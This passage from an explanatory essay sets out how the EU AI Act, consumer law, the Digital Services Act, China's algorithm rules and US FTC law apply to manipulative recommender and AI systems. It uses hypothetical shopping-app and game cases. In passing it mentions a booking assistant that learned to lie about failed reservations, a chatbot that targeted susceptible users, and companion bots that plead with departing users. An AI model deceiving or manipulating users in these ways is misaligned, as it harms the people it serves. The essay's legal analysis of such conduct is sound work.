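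The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation and the system learned it from its training data or because it earned a higher score in training. This would cover a booking assistant that learned to lie about failed reservations, provided the lies did enough harm. A company has a defence if the manipulation was incidental and the company had taken suitable precautions against any serious harm that was likely.

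The technique must also distort behaviour "materially", meaning that it substantially reduces people's ability to make an informed decision and so leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. According to the European Commission, an informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect one's own behaviour. Few users of a ranked feed know all of this.

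Authorities normally consider a system's effect on an average member of the group it targets. Under that standard, they could miss a chatbot like the one in Williams and colleagues' simulations, which singled out a few susceptible users. But the guidelines also let authorities examine the effect on particular individuals when manipulation is highly personalised.

Finally, the distorted behaviour must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to the person or to somebody else. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The Act doesn't define "significant", but the Commission lists severity, duration, the number of people affected and their vulnerability among the things to consider. Bruises and temporary discomfort normally don't count as significant.

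Under Article 5(1)(b), an authority doesn't have to show that the system impaired an informed decision, since the people this rule protects may already be less able to make one. One of the European Commission's examples is a game that analyses each child's behaviour and uses personalised, unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. This breaks the law if it seriously harms children, for instance through lost sleep and poor schoolwork. Poverty and heavy debt can count as vulnerabilities under this rule, but loneliness doesn't.

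### A few cents from each of ten million people

Suppose a shopping app has 10 million adult users and gives out small discounts at two shops. A learning system hides many of one shop's discounts by placing them when users are likely to visit the other shop. Each user misses out on 3 cents of discounts a week, or €1.56 a year, which adds up to €15.6 million a year across all users.

Now suppose a phone game places rare creatures outside shops that pay for visits, without telling players about the payments.

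| Condition | Hidden reward schedule | Game that draws crowds to shops |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | Yes, because it learned when to place the discounts | Only if a learning system places the creatures |
| Forbidden technique | Probably. It exploits the fact that users see only the discounts they find | Doubtful. The fun is real, though the payments are secret |
| Material distortion | Probably. Users can't compare the shops properly | Possibly for the visit, but players can still decide what to buy |
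| Significant harm | Probably not | Not from a walk and a coffee |

The schedule is the clearer case of manipulation, but it probably isn't banned because the loss to each person is so small. The guidelines leave some room for argument, because the number of people affected is relevant, yet the effects on individuals must be "always material and significant". Both can hold if large numbers can make a moderate harm significant but not a trivial one. The European Commission also wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high, and a narrow reading favours the app.

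Repetition could change the result, because the guidelines allow authorities to consider cumulative effects. If the app cost each user 3 cents fifty times a day, each would lose about €550 a year.

The game could also do serious harm even if nobody spent much money. If it sent 5,000 players into a street with room for 1,000, its operator could foresee injuries. The case would then depend on whether the game was manipulative or just popular. A rival café might lose most of its customers, but the ban would apply only if manipulation, rather than ordinary competition, had drawn them away.

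The law has a similar gap for elections, because a platform could secretly swing one without injuring any voter or costing anyone money. The guidelines mention harm to society mainly as something that can accompany harm to individuals, so it is doubtful whether a changed election result alone would count as the harm the law requires.

### Consumer law

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 is better suited to both cases. It forbids businesses to mislead or unduly pressure consumers and, according to the European Commission, does not require significant harm. An authority only has to show that a practice is likely to change an average consumer's decision about a transaction. In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice held that deciding to enter a shop counts as such a decision. The game's secret payments could therefore break consumer law even if no player bought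 anything.

In practice, the schedule would be hard to detect, because someone who loses €1.56 a year without knowing it won't complain. An authority would need the app's records to find it.

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed to replace the directive with a Digital Fairness Act. The Society for Computers & Law's *Digital Fairness Act* explains that the proposal keeps the general ban on unfair practices but adds specific rules on manipulative interfaces, addictive design and personalisation that exploits vulnerabilities. The personalisation rules might cover the shopping app, depending on the final wording. Cyprus Mail's *EU to ban misleading online sales tactics and subscription traps* (2026) reports that the proposal now goes to the European Parliament and the member states, so none of it is law yet.

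The proposal would let users switch off addictive features such as endless scrolling. It would also ban companies from selling minors "loot boxes", virtual packages whose contents the buyer learns only after paying. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* reports that fines could reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. It also quotes members of the European Parliament who object that the off switch leaves responsibility with users. One of the largest political groups wants addictive features to stay off until a user explicitly agrees to them.

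Default settings strongly influence what people do, which supports the critics' case. The proposal itself would ban pre-ticked boxes, yet it would let companies leave addictive features on by default.

### Rules for large platforms

The Digital Services Act, another EU law, regulates online platforms. Article 25 forbids interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, but it doesn't apply to practices already covered by consumer or data-protection law. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main factors that determine their recommendations. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have further duties, such as offering a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling the user (Article 38).

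That option helps people who want to avoid a personalised feed, but the experiment on X suggests that switching to it may not undo the effects the feed has already had.

Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act are more useful against small harms that affect many people. They require the largest platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to elections, public health and users' mental well-being. An authority can examine a feed's effect on a whole population without first finding a user who was seriously harmed. But these duties wouldn't apply to a city's lantern game or a medium-sized shopping app.

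The Commission has begun to use these powers against feeds. In February 2026 it reached a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the law through features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and its personalised recommender. It also criticised the company's assessment of how these features could harm users (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). Possible remedies include disabling infinite scroll and introducing effective breaks, including at night (Verfassungsblog, 2026). In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary finding about Facebook and Instagram. Meta must change key features or face a fine that could reach billions of euros (NL Times, *Addictive design*, 2026).

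A second finding against TikTok, on 6 November, concerned the recommendations themselves. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes "rabbit holes", in which a user who watches videos about sadness or body image gets more and more of them. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the Commission concluded TikTok had neither assessed this risk properly nor done enough to reduce it, and that the reasoning could extend to other large platforms with similar feeds.

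Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026) reports that the Commission suggested, among other changes, that TikTok rely more on what users explicitly ask for and stop using viewing time to choose videos. This goes further than an off switch for autoplay because it would change what the recommender responds to. It would weaken the incentive to make people watch for longer, but a feed can also influence what people ask for.

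All these findings are preliminary, and the companies can still defend themselves. The Commission has made more progress on Meta's forms for reporting illegal content. On 30 November 2026 it made Meta's commitments binding, including one to cut the reporting process from between 11 and 20 clicks to two. Meta will also remove "emotionally manipulative language", such as prompts to consult a lawyer first, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. Judging what a feed does to people is harder than counting clicks, because an authority needs internal data and a good deal of science to do it.

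### China

China has regulated recommendation algorithms directly since March 2022. Its Provisions on the Management of Algorithmic Recommendations in Internet Information Services forbid algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. Providers must let people switch off personalised recommendations and may not charge them unreasonably different prices based on their habits. Platforms that assign work must also protect workers' pay and rest, which is relevant to ride-hailing apps that encourage drivers to take one more trip.

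China's rules on recommendation algorithms apply to more kinds of steering than the EU's AI Act does, and their ban on addictive algorithms doesn't require proof of significant harm. The maximum fine is small, however, at 100,000 yuan (roughly €12,000). Although the rules restrict steering for profit, they also require providers to promote "mainstream" values, which means steering people towards values the state approves of.

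Rules on humanlike AI services followed on 15 July 2026. China's internet regulator had published a draft in December 2025 that would have forbidden providers from designing services to addict users or replace human contact. The draft also called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use and an easy way to leave a companion service. Such an exit rule would apply to chatbots that plead with users who try to say goodbye.

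### The United States

The US has no federal equivalent of the AI Act's manipulation ban, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. In a 1980 policy statement, the FTC said that a small harm to a large number of people can be a substantial injury.

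For the shopping app, the AI Act's threshold depends heavily on the €1.56 each user loses, while the FTC could count the full €15.6 million if the users were American. The users couldn't reasonably avoid a loss they couldn't see, and the schedule gives them no obvious benefit in return. The FTC has already pursued a company over individually small losses. In 2022 Epic Games agreed to pay $245 million after the FTC accused it of using confusing buttons in the game *Fortnite* that led players to make unwanted purchases.

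State governments have led some of the largest cases over addictive design. Khaleej Times reports that TikTok avoided a trial in September 2026 by agreeing to pay Alabama at least $100 million and to introduce time limits and other restrictions for teenagers. A month earlier, Meta settled a lawsuit in which most US states accused it of deliberately hooking children and concealing its own research on the harm. TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content* puts that settlement at nearly $16.7 billion, but only in passing, so the figure needs confirmation.

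If the figure is right, American lawsuits have cost Meta more than a maximum fine under the Digital Services Act probably would. But a settlement doesn't establish that a design is illegal. The next company to be sued can still argue that its feed is different, or that free speech law protects its choice of what to show.

### A government that steers for safety

A city couldn't escape the AI Act's ban simply by calling its crowd control a safety measure. The Act covers public authorities as well as companies, though it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The European Commission points out that road safety isn't national security, and that police work and public security remain within the Act.

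But the city probably wouldn't need an exemption, because the ban wouldn't apply if its hidden game thinned out a crowd without causing anyone significant harm. According to the guidelines, even a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking falls outside the ban, because the health benefits outweigh any temporary discomfort. A city could make a similar argument for most steering that improves safety, even if residents would object to the method.

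The other laws offer little protection from such a city. EU consumer law covers businesses dealing with consumers, and the FTC's powers concern commerce. The Digital Services Act and China's algorithm rules regulate online services, so neither would cover traffic lights that steer drivers. Data-protection law, constitutional rights and ordinary administrative law still limit what a government may do, but none of them generally forbids hidden steering that does no harm.

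The national security exemption is a wider gap, because it depends on what a system is for, not on who runs it. Suppose a government asked the model-sharing site to use a separate ranking system solely to stop terrorists from obtaining dangerous models. The AI Act might not apply to that system, even though a private company ran it. If the exemption applied, programmers whose work disappeared from the search results would have no claim under the Act, however much they lost. The site would lose the exemption if it also used the system to sell advertising.
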